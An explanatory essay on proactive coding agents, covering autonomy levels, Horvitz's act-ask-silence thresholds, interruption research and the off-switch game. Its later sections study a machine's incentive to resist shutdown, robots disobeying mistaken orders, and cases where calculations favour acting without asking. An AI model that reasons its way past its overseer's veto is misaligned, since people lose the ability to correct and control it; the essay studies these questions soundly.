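# How much initiative should a proactive AI assistant take? Human oversight, delegated decisions and developers' skills

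## What is a proactive assistant, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A proactive assistant is a computer program that can begin helping before anyone asks it to, while most software waits for a command. It monitors what a person is doing and the systems that person works with, then speaks up, asks a question, does some work or stays silent.

The idea of a proactive assistant is older than current AI. In 1997 the computer scientists Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman debated it in public. Maes wanted software agents that would learn a user's habits and take over tasks, because computers had become too complicated for people to direct every step. Shneiderman preferred "direct manipulation", in which people see the things they are working on and act on them themselves, so they can predict what the software will do and take responsibility for the result. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026),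 in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, trace today's proactive programming tools back to that period. Both work at Google Labs, which builds one of those tools.

### A coding agent's working day

The old debate has become most concrete in programming, because programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose code changes over many steps. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules.

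Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges sales tax twice, and a developer tells the agent to fix it. The agent works in a repository, which holds a project's code and a record of past changes. It finds the tax calculation, edits two files and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. One test fails, so the agent reads the error message, revises its edit and runs the tests again. When they pass, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code, which shows colleagues every altered line. A colleague reads it and may ask for changes. The fix joins the shared code only when the colleague accepts it.

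The agent may stop partway through to show a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent carries it out. For example, it may show one if the fix requires a new software package from the internet. A developer who tires of these prompts can turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent run some or all commands without them.

Auto-approve changes the agent's authority, meaning what people have permitted it to do, but not its abilities. An agent can be dangerous when its abilities exceed its authority. For example, an agent that finds a database password in a configuration file is able to delete the customer records, even though nobody gave it the authority to. Choosing the setting is also a small example of a meta-decision, a decision about how and by whom another decision is made.

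### Autonomy and proactivity

Autonomy is how much an assistant does without supervision once a task has begun. Proactivity, or initiative, is deciding whether and when to begin something without being asked. In the tax repair, the agent worked alone after a developer requested the job, so it showed autonomy but not proactivity. People conflate the two in everyday talk about "autonomous agents", and more so in product announcements.

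Autonomy is also different from power. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do almost nothing but arithmetic, yet it is highly autonomous if it does sums all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools but little autonomy, because it constantly checks with its user.

Since autonomy and initiative vary separately, there are four combinations. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gives each a name:

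- **Instruction** (low autonomy, low initiative). A developer pastes an error message into a chatbot, reads the explanation and asks a follow-up question. Nothing happens between questions.
- **Delegation** (high autonomy, low initiative). The tax repair belongs here. Weiss's own example is a researcher who sets up a chain of agents to extract details from a pile of papers, then checks the results.
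- **Assistance** (low autonomy, high initiative). Weiss describes agents inside a text editor that comment, unprompted, on the claims in the writer's latest changes. A programming equivalent would flag a likely bug as the developer types and leave the code alone.
- **Co-creation** (high autonomy, high initiative). An agent picks up that last night's tests began to fail, traces the cause and opens a pull request with a repair that nobody requested.

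In Weiss's tamer example of co-creation, agents sort research material into themes, and the user revises the themes until satisfied. A person still starts the analysis, so the example shows high autonomy more clearly than high initiative. Convincing examples of the fourth combination are harder to find in products than the label "proactive" suggests.

Bui and Evangelopoulos make the same point with a scale for initiative alone, which has three levels.

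At the first level, *reactive*, the agent runs only when the developer starts an interaction. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of tab-completion, where the editor guesses the rest of a line and nothing happens until the programmer presses a key. Reactive agents can also do larger jobs, and Bui and Evangelopoulos put Cursor's Background Agents, which take on whole programming tasks, at this level.

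At the second level, *scheduled*, the agent runs at set times or when a predefined event occurs, such as a new bug report. Jules, with its scheduled tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines are at this level. The agent may filter or rank what it reports. The developer may accept or dismiss the report, but the agent does not learn from dismissals when to interrupt.

The third level, *situation-aware*, is mostly a proposal. Such an agent would follow a continuous stream of events and weigh the likely benefit of speaking against the time and concentration the person would lose to the interruption. It could choose to stay silent, and it would adjust to each developer's responses. Bui and Evangelopoulos imagine a payment company announcing that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. The developer is busy with an unrelated emergency and no tests are failing, so the agent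 stays silent. It speaks later, when the developer starts editing the checkout code, warnings appear in the test results and the team agrees to migrate that week. Bui and Evangelopoulos checked the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found none at this level. The only entry they placed there was a reference architecture, a design for others to build from.

The middle level is the easiest to misclassify. If an agent runs at six every morning, it does so because a person scheduled it, so it has little initiative in the sense defined above. Bui and Evangelopoulos are careful about this. The Google Labs companion piece is less careful, labelling the same level "Proactive" and placing Google's own Jules there.

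### In, on and out of the loop

Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on what a person can do about a decision before it takes effect. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve the decision first. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch used these three categories in a 2012 report on autonomous weapons, where the decision was whether to fire.

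The terms describe single decisions better than whole systems. During the tax repair, the developer was out of the loop when the agent chose which files to read, on the loop while watching it edit them, and in the loop for the decision about the new package. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells readers little unless it specifies which decisions it means.

Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human adds anything. The overseer error rate is how often the person approves a harmful action or rejects a good one. Weiss's patterns assume a user with enough expertise in the field to judge the output, so Weiss excludes novices. Long use of an agent might erode that expertise through deskilling, the loss of an existing ability because a machine now exercises it. For example, an experienced developer who no longer traces bugs by hand may get worse at it.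 For a beginner who has never traced a bug, the risk is to skill formation, which means gaining the ability in the first place.

### Two scales, and what they leave out

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were grading the division of labour between people and computers long before coding agents existed. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to correct the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but Sheridan replies in the book that the report was never meant to provide that guidance.

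The ten levels, in condensed form, are below. The last column applies the definitions of the loop given above.

| Level | Who does what | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task | in the loop |
| 2 | The computer offers options | in the loop |
| 3 | The computer offers options and recommends one | in the loop |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person decides whether to perform it | in the loop |
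| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves | in the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and allows time for the person to stop it | on the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the task, then tells the person | out of the loop |
| 8 | The computer does the task and reports only if asked | out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer does the task and determines whether to report | out of the loop |
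| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the task, does it, and determines whether to report | out of the loop |

A permission prompt is level 5. Auto-approve moves the agent to level 6 if the developer is watching and can stop it in time, and to level 7 or higher if the developer is away.

Feng and colleagues instead grade the role left to the user. They compare five designs that handle the same request, for research on the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools. An *operator* plans and drives the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work, but may have no means of taking over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an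 obstacle it cannot clear, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The difference between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver is subtle. Near the end of a job, an agent may ask a consultant what the final report should look like, whereas it would pick a format itself and then ask an approver to accept it. Both users are in the loop for that decision, but the consultant has far more say in it.

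Because the agent's abilities stay the same across all five designs, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a choice its developers make and need not rise as models improve. That seems right as a point about design, but the framework does not address whether competition leaves developers free to choose a low level of autonomy.

Neither scale measures who starts the work. Sheridan and Verplank's levels track who generates the options, who selects one, who carries it out and who is told afterwards. They take the task as given, since the operator on a ship already wants an object brought up from the seabed. Only the tenth level covers whether to do the task at all, and it combines that decision with complete independence in everything else. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever "issues an initial request", so someone other than the agent always starts the task. They do allow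 an agent at the lowest level to offer unrequested suggestions, as long as it waits for approval before acting on them.

Someone choosing an assistant needs to know how much initiative it takes as well as how much autonomy it has. An assistant that interrupts a developer forty times a day with suggestions but never changes a file would sit near the bottom of both scales despite its initiative, while an agent that works quietly overnight on one assigned repair would sit near the top.

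### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, a coding agent could not work alone long enough for much of this to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the change with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

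The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a nominal ten hours might be a little over four, or 23. A 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, so someone has to work out which ones failed.

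A time horizon also describes performance on tasks that people chose and handed over. Results are weaker on work that is closer to choosing the task. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is very different from spotting a bug worth fixing, so this is only weak evidence about initiative in programming, but it suggests that models may be better at finishing work than at judging which work to start.

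People inside the leading laboratories still do much of the steering. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory counted a change as fully autonomous when a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction, so the 88% can include changes in which AI wrote every line and an engineer corrected its course three times. Counting instructions also cannot separate the corrections a change needed from those an engineer gave out of habit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise lists among its findings on AI research that "humans remain involved", though Google has an interest in reporting this about its own work.

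## How can an assistant decide whether to act, ask or stay silent?

Two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debate, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a way to combine automation with direct control. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's rule is that the software should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

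### LookOut

When a user opened an email, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar.

If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. In a middle range, it asked whether the user wanted help. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct or discard.

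Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles aim to reduce the trouble that wrong guesses cause users. If the user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If it could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week, so that the user would not have to correct a wrong date. A user who wanted help that LookOut had not offered could click an icon to get it.

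Horvitz handled timing separately. Records of a few users showed that they spent more time reading longer messages before turning to the calendar, up to a limit, so LookOut adjusted the delay before its offers to the length of the message.

### One threshold, then two

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, u, which is a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility (EU) of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

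EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(don't act) = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each equation is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p\*, and the assistant should act only when p is above it. Solving for the crossing point gives

p\* = L / (L + B)

where L is the loss from acting when the user didn't want it, and B is the benefit of acting when the user did, each compared with doing nothing. Only the ratio of L to B matters. If an unwanted action does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is two-thirds, whatever the units.

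Asking adds a third line to the graph. Horvitz points out that an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but that asking first is usually worth less than doing what the user wanted. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can be the highest of the three in the middle of the graph. When it is, there are two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting.

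Suppose a coding agent notices a failing test and has a repair ready. These numbers are invented. Making the repair is worth +10 if the developer wants it and −20 if not, because the developer then has to find the change and undo it. Asking first is worth +7 if the developer wants the repair, since reading and answering takes time, and −2 if not. Silence is worth 0. Then:

EU(act) = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

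EU(ask) = 7p − 2(1 − p) = 9p − 2

The agent should stay silent when p is below 2/9 (0.22), act when p is above 18/21 (0.86), and ask when p is in between. When p is 0.5, for example, acting is worth −5 and asking is worth +2.5, so the agent should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to acting at 0.67.

The thresholds depend on the stakes. Suppose the repair would alter live customer data, which raises the penalty for an unwanted repair from 20 to 200. The agent should then act without asking only if p is above 0.985.

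If the developer in the original repair example is concentrating hard, the interruption lowers the value of asking by 5, to +2 or −7. If the repair also runs in the background and interrupts nobody, asking is never the best choice. The agent should stay silent up to p = 0.67 and act above it.

| Situation | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
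| An unwanted action costs 200 | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.985 | above 0.985 |
| Asking costs 5 more; acting is quiet | below 0.67 | never | above 0.67 |
| Asking and acting both cost 5 more | below 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| Asking costs 5 more; acting is quiet; an unwanted action costs 200 | below 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.96 | above 0.96 |

I think the third row matters most for coding agents. At p = 0.75, an agent with the original numbers would ask. When the developer is busy, the same agent with the same evidence acts without asking, solely to avoid interrupting them. One in four of those repairs will be unwanted, and the developer may not notice until later.

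Horvitz also discussed concentration, but in LookOut it had the opposite effect and raised the threshold for acting. LookOut acted by opening a window on the user's screen, so an unwanted action was worse for a user who was concentrating on other work. A coding agent, by contrast, can edit files without showing anything.

The last two rows partly support the rule. Asking still makes sense if the action would interrupt as much as the question, or if an unwanted action would do enough harm. Problems arise when an action interrupts little and someone has judged the harm from its mistakes to be small.

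*(The first-person judgement above is a weighing of the invented example, not a finding by Horvitz.)*

### Four actions for a coding agent

Bui and Evangelopoulos adapt Horvitz's rule to programming by giving the agent four choices. It can *notify* the developer of a change, *question* the developer about something unclear, *draft* a piece of work such as a patch or a review comment, or *stay silent*. It should pick the action, a, with the highest value of

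E[U(o; θ)] − Cost(s, a; θ)

Here o is the outcome, such as a reply or a change to the code, and U is how useful that outcome is to the developer. The developer's current state, s, includes open files, deadlines and calendar, and θ is what the agent has learned about this developer. E is the average over possible outcomes, given that state and recent events. The second term is the interruption cost, which Horvitz had included in the utilities. If no message is worth the interruption, the agent stays silent.

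None of the four actions puts a change into the shared code by itself. An unwanted draft does less harm than an unwanted finished change because it is only a proposal. Suppose that, in the invented example, a draft is worth +8 if wanted and −3 if not. The agent should then ask at probabilities between 0.22 and 0.50, draft between 0.50 and 0.89, and make the repair only above 0.89. Drafting replaces asking over much of the range where the agent would otherwise have asked, and replaces acting over some of the range where it would have acted.

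Bui and Evangelopoulos also set four checks for anything the agent shows. Their scenario of the payment company with a two-week deadline illustrates these checks.

The assistant can first check whether the message is relevant now. The news can safely wait while the developer handles an unrelated emergency, but not once work starts on the checkout code.

The message must also be grounded, meaning a reviewer could trace the evidence for it. By the time the agent speaks, it can cite the release note, the lines of code that call the old version, a ticket in the team's current plan, warnings from the automated tests and a chat thread where the team agreed to migrate.

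The agent has to match its action to the situation. A notification is appropriate when it only has news to report. If the developer then asks it to handle the routine parts of the migration, it can prepare a draft.

Finally, the agent must be able to learn from the developer's responses. If the developer keeps dismissing minor alerts during focused work, the agent should delay similar ones but still show an urgent migration risk.

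In Horvitz's terms, the probability that the developer wants to hear about the migration rises over the two weeks, and so does the harm of staying silent. If the harm of silence when help is wanted is set at 10 instead of 0, the threshold for asking in the invented example falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

The scenario also depends on the agent being able to speak later. A formula for a single moment captures this only if the value of silence includes that chance. *PASK* (2026), a design for a proactive agent with long-term memory, instead adds up the value of help over time and subtracts a weighted penalty for interrupting at each step. An agent that maximises this total has a reason to wait for better evidence.

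Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signals such as idle time, typing rhythm, test activity, the calendar and recent dismissals. They also want agents to log the messages they withhold, because otherwise nobody can judge whether staying silent was the right choice. They present no measurements.

### What an interruption costs

Google Labs makes a broader case for this kind of initiative in an essay. It argues that the agent should keep track of a project because a model can save and restore its working state in milliseconds, while human memory is slow and loses details. It expects the best tools to protect a developer's focus, and it argues that staying silent can be as valuable as speaking.

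But the essay uses "silent" in two ways. Sometimes a silent agent holds back a message, and sometimes it works in the background, finding opportunities in the code and turning them into pull requests. The second kind matches the third row of the table above, where the agent protects the developer's attention by acting without asking. Google Labs makes Jules, so it has a commercial interest in developers handing over more work. The essay's argument also relies on interruptions being very disruptive, and the evidence for that is more mixed than its phrase "biological tax" suggests.

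The most striking numbers come from Bui and Evangelopoulos, who give recovery times of 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security work. They cite a 2024 paper, *Breaking the Flow*, but its experiment did not measure recovery times, so it doesn't support these numbers. They also list the wrong authors for the paper.

Ma, Huang and Leach, in *Breaking the Flow* (2024), had 20 computer science students write, read and review code in a laboratory made to look like an office. Pop-up messages appeared on their screens, and people came in to ask questions. Two of the pop-ups appeared to come from the researcher in charge, and each added about 164 seconds to the time a student spent on a code-reading problem. In-person visits had no significant effect on that task.

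The other results are harder to interpret. Interruptions more than doubled the time students spent on the easiest reading problem but added only 9% on the hardest, an increase that could be chance. An agent that assumed interruptions disrupt harder work more would predict the opposite. Students also reported more stress from visits in person than from pop-ups, while their heart-rate measurements suggested less. Because the study had only 20 students and its effects were so uneven, it is better evidence that the disruption varies than of how large it is.

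Programmers often take a while to start editing again after a break. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2009), analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session after any gap of at least 15 minutes. Among sessions with any editing, the first edit came within a minute in only 10%, and after more than half an hour in about 30%. However, the recordings don't show the reason for each break, which may have been lunch, and programmers may have spent some of the delay on debugging that needed no edits.

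Lost time may also be the wrong measure of an interruption's harm. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke gave 48 people a set of office emails to answer. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20 minutes when interrupted and 23 when not, and made no more errors. But when interrupted, they wrote shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. An agent that measured only speed would interrupt more often without accounting for these effects.

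Coding agents create a new opportunity to interrupt people, during the minutes they spend waiting for an agent to finish. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users about these waits. Most switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended. Pu and colleagues suggest that interrupting a person who is already waiting may be less disruptive, and they built a side panel that shows the agent's decisions and possible next steps during the wait. In a trial with 16 people, participants felt less distracted with the panel, but their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the main task.

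Interviewees preferred help that they could start themselves and easily ignore. One expected to respond to a prominent suggestion with "don't tell me what to do". That reaction is another drawback of prominent suggestions, and it has little to do with the time they take.

### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with defaults, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold amounts to choosing utilities without stating them. In the invented example, a developer who lets the agent act only above 0.95 has in effect rated the harm of an unwanted repair at 59, almost six times the benefit of a wanted one. Few people would choose 59 if asked to rate that harm directly. When users keep the defaults, the company that ships the assistant decides how much value to place on their attention.

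Fixed utilities are also unrealistic. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a chance to help does more harm near a deadline, and that a needless offer does less harm when the user is visibly stuck. Their own system, *PRISM*, a modern version of Horvitz's threshold, still treats the harm from each mistake as constant.

The probability is a bigger problem because it has to be calibrated. When the assistant gives a probability of 80%, the user should want the action about 80% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested a rule that uses one probability that the user needs help and another that the user would accept it. The rule sets its threshold according to how harmful needless offers and missed help are. They first ran it on a model with uncalibrated probabilities and scored it with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both needless and missed offers.

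A simple cut-off of 0.5 scored 80.7, higher than two more principled rules. A threshold calculated from the costs scored 46.8 because it missed more than 60% of the moments when help was due. A threshold that also took the user's need into account scored 70.3.

After special training, the full system scored 86.6. Recalibrating the trained model's probabilities added only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement had other causes. Three language models supplied the test's correct answers, though they agreed with human volunteers on 89% of a sample.

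Fu and colleagues also found that 62.5% of their system's offers were false alarms when it considered only how likely users were to accept help, not whether they needed it. They attribute this to people often accepting help that is useful but badly timed. An assistant that treats every accepted offer as a success could therefore learn to interrupt too much.

Even when a developer wants a repair, a coding agent may get it wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on all five benchmarks in the study. Horvitz's rule needs both the probability that the user wants the action and the probability that the agent will get it right,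 and these results concern only the second.

Suppose one wanted repair in five goes wrong, and a botched repair does as much harm as an unwanted one. The average value of a wanted repair then falls from +10 to +4, and the value of asking first falls from +7 to +1. The threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.86, but the threshold between silence and asking rises from 0.22 to 0.67. The agent should stay silent far more often, because asking developers whether they want a repair doesn't make the repair more likely to work. An agent that assumes its repairs always work will offer help when it should stay silent.

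### What the rule leaves out

Horvitz's rule can handle irreversible harm, but only if somebody assigns a number to it. The rule distinguishes a deleted database from an edit that a developer can undo only by the utility of an unwanted action. As that harm grows, the threshold for acting approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the harm is set at 2,000, the agent in the example may still act without asking when p is above 0.9985. Checking that an agent's probabilities are that accurate would take thousands of comparable cases, which no single developer will supply. For dangerous actions, a fixed prohibition is more credible than a very high threshold. Fu and colleagues similarly want hard limits on silence, so that a calculation about interruptions can't suppress a critical security warning.

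The utilities also have to reflect a developer's wish to make a decision personally. Some developers would rather choose a software package themselves than have an agent correctly guess their choice. If a correct guess made without asking has a utility of 6 for such a developer, and being asked has a utility of 7, the agent should never act without asking, even when it is certain of the answer. This preference is easy to represent mathematically, but an agent that learns only from whether developers keep its changes will count a correct guess as a success, even when the developer would have preferred to be asked.

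Effects on skill are harder to include. Not having to work out one repair makes almost no difference to a developer's skills, so a rule that considers one decision at a time will reasonably value the loss at zero, and will do so again for each of the next thousand repairs. The formula in *PASK* adds up help and interruption over time, but neither term covers what the person stops learning.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) object in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that a rule like Horvitz's selects an action within a task that the system takes as given. Its probabilities cover only what the system already represents, so an assistant can be confident and well calibrated about the wrong question. For example, an agent may be 95% sure that a developer wants a failing test repaired, and be right, even though the feature being tested should have been removed months ago. Kaur and colleagues add that early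 action can destroy the evidence of such a mistake. Once the agent has repaired the test, there is no failure to give anyone a reason to look at the feature.

Asking the developer might have revealed that, and the +7 in the example doesn't include this benefit. But the +7 also leaves out the chance that the developer's answer is wrong, which would lower it.

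## How much is a human veto worth?

A permission prompt lets the developer veto the agent's proposed action. The failing-test example used an assumed number for the value of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to derive that value from what the human knows and the assistant doesn't.

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. "The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone if it were unsure of its goal and designed to learn it from people.

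### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot could equally be a coding agent. It aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot has three options:

- **Act** without asking, which yields U.
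- **Stop**, which yields 0.
- **Propose** the action and wait. This yields U if the human approves and 0 if the human rejects it.

A perfectly rational human approves when U is zero or more and rejects when U is negative. The proof that proposing is never worse then takes four steps:

1. If U is positive, the human approves. Proposing yields U, the same as acting and more than stopping.
2. If U is negative, the human rejects. Proposing yields 0, the same as stopping and more than acting.
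3. If U is zero, all three options yield 0. So proposing is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, and therefore also on average.
4. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, proposing is strictly better on average than both alternatives.

In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, because the veto has no downside and prevents the action in the 1% of cases where it would be bad.

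The proof assumes that the human knows U and never makes a mistake, that asking has no downside, and that the game ends after one decision. It also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

### The value of an answer

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting alone yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A perfect overseer approves the good actions and rejects the harmful ones, so asking yields an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The veto is therefore worth 7 − 1 = 6, which is the average harm it prevents.

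Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is the expected result of deciding after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of deciding now. Asking has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, however unsure it is.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a rule for language-model agents. The agent estimates the value of each possible question, subtracts a fixed amount for the user's effort, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. If that amount is 3 in the example, asking a perfect overseer still has a net value of 3.

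This rule takes account of the stakes, unlike a simple confidence cut-off. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When asking questions carried almost no penalty, the rule scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off. Across all the tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### Overseers who make mistakes

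Now let the overseer make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. Asking yields

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This beats acting alone only when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If each question costs 3, the limit falls to 3/13, or about 0.23.

| Who decides | Yield if questions are free | Yield if each question costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer | 7 | 4 |
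| Overseer who errs 10% of the time | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Overseer who errs 30% of the time | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Overseer who approves everything | 1 | −2 |
| Agent acting alone | 1 | 1 |

An overseer who approves everything adds nothing, and is worse than no overseer if asking questions has any downside. But this overseer is wrong about only 30% of proposals, the same share as the overseer in the row above, so we can't tell the two apart from a single error rate.

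*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula with separate error rates. If r is the probability that the human rejects a good action and m is the probability that they approve a harmful one, asking yields 7(1 − r) − 6m in this example. A human who approves everything has r = 0 and m = 1, so asking yields 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that some people shouldn't have a veto. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. When they modelled a fallible adult, they assumed mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That seems optimistic for code, where one wrong character in a deletion command can be disastrous and easy to miss.

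### What the overseer can see

Even a perfectly rational overseer can make a bad decision if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which.

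| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer.

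But this is partly an argument for better prompts. If the prompt also showed which version the code was for, the user could approve only matching code, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can leave the decision to a rational human if it can communicate everything it has observed. Partial communication is less dependable, and in some of their examples it makes the best assistant defer less.

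A veto's worth also depends on how much the person is asked to approve at once. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step. Asking about every step would reduce those mistakes, but they call a household robot practically useless if it asks before picking up each mug.

They also show why an overseer needs more than two answers. Over 100 rounds, a robot that hears "switch off" after proposing a bad action has a reason to stay on, because it might find a good action later. In their example, adding the answer "wait" fixes this, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the job. For a coding agent, the equivalent of "wait" is "no, try something else".

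### Should an assistant obey a mistaken order?

If overseers make mistakes, an assistant could sometimes do better by disobeying them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. They proved that when the human isn't perfectly rational, an ideal robot of this kind outperforms one that always obeys. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

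The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the things the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient one. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because it made the robot more obedient while still letting it learn the right preferences.

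For example, a coding agent's model of a developer might include speed and test results but not software licences. If the developer rejects a fast package because of its licence, the rejection would look to the agent like an inexplicable mistake, and overruling the developer would look helpful.

Milli and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if the model can't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for obedience is therefore strongest when nobody knows how good the assistant's model is, as is usual with a new coding agent and an unfamiliar project.

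### The confident assistant

A second objection is that an assistant has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.7 to 0.95, acting alone yields 8.5 and asking a perfect overseer yields 9.5. Asking an overseer with error rate e yields 9.5 − 10.5e, which is better than acting alone only if e is below about 0.095. A veto from an overseer who errs 10% of the time added 4.7 when the probability was 0.7, but at 0.95 it reduces the yield slightly, from 8.5 to 8.45.

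*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a more extreme case. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for its user, and thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking a perfect user yields 40.5. If the user gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

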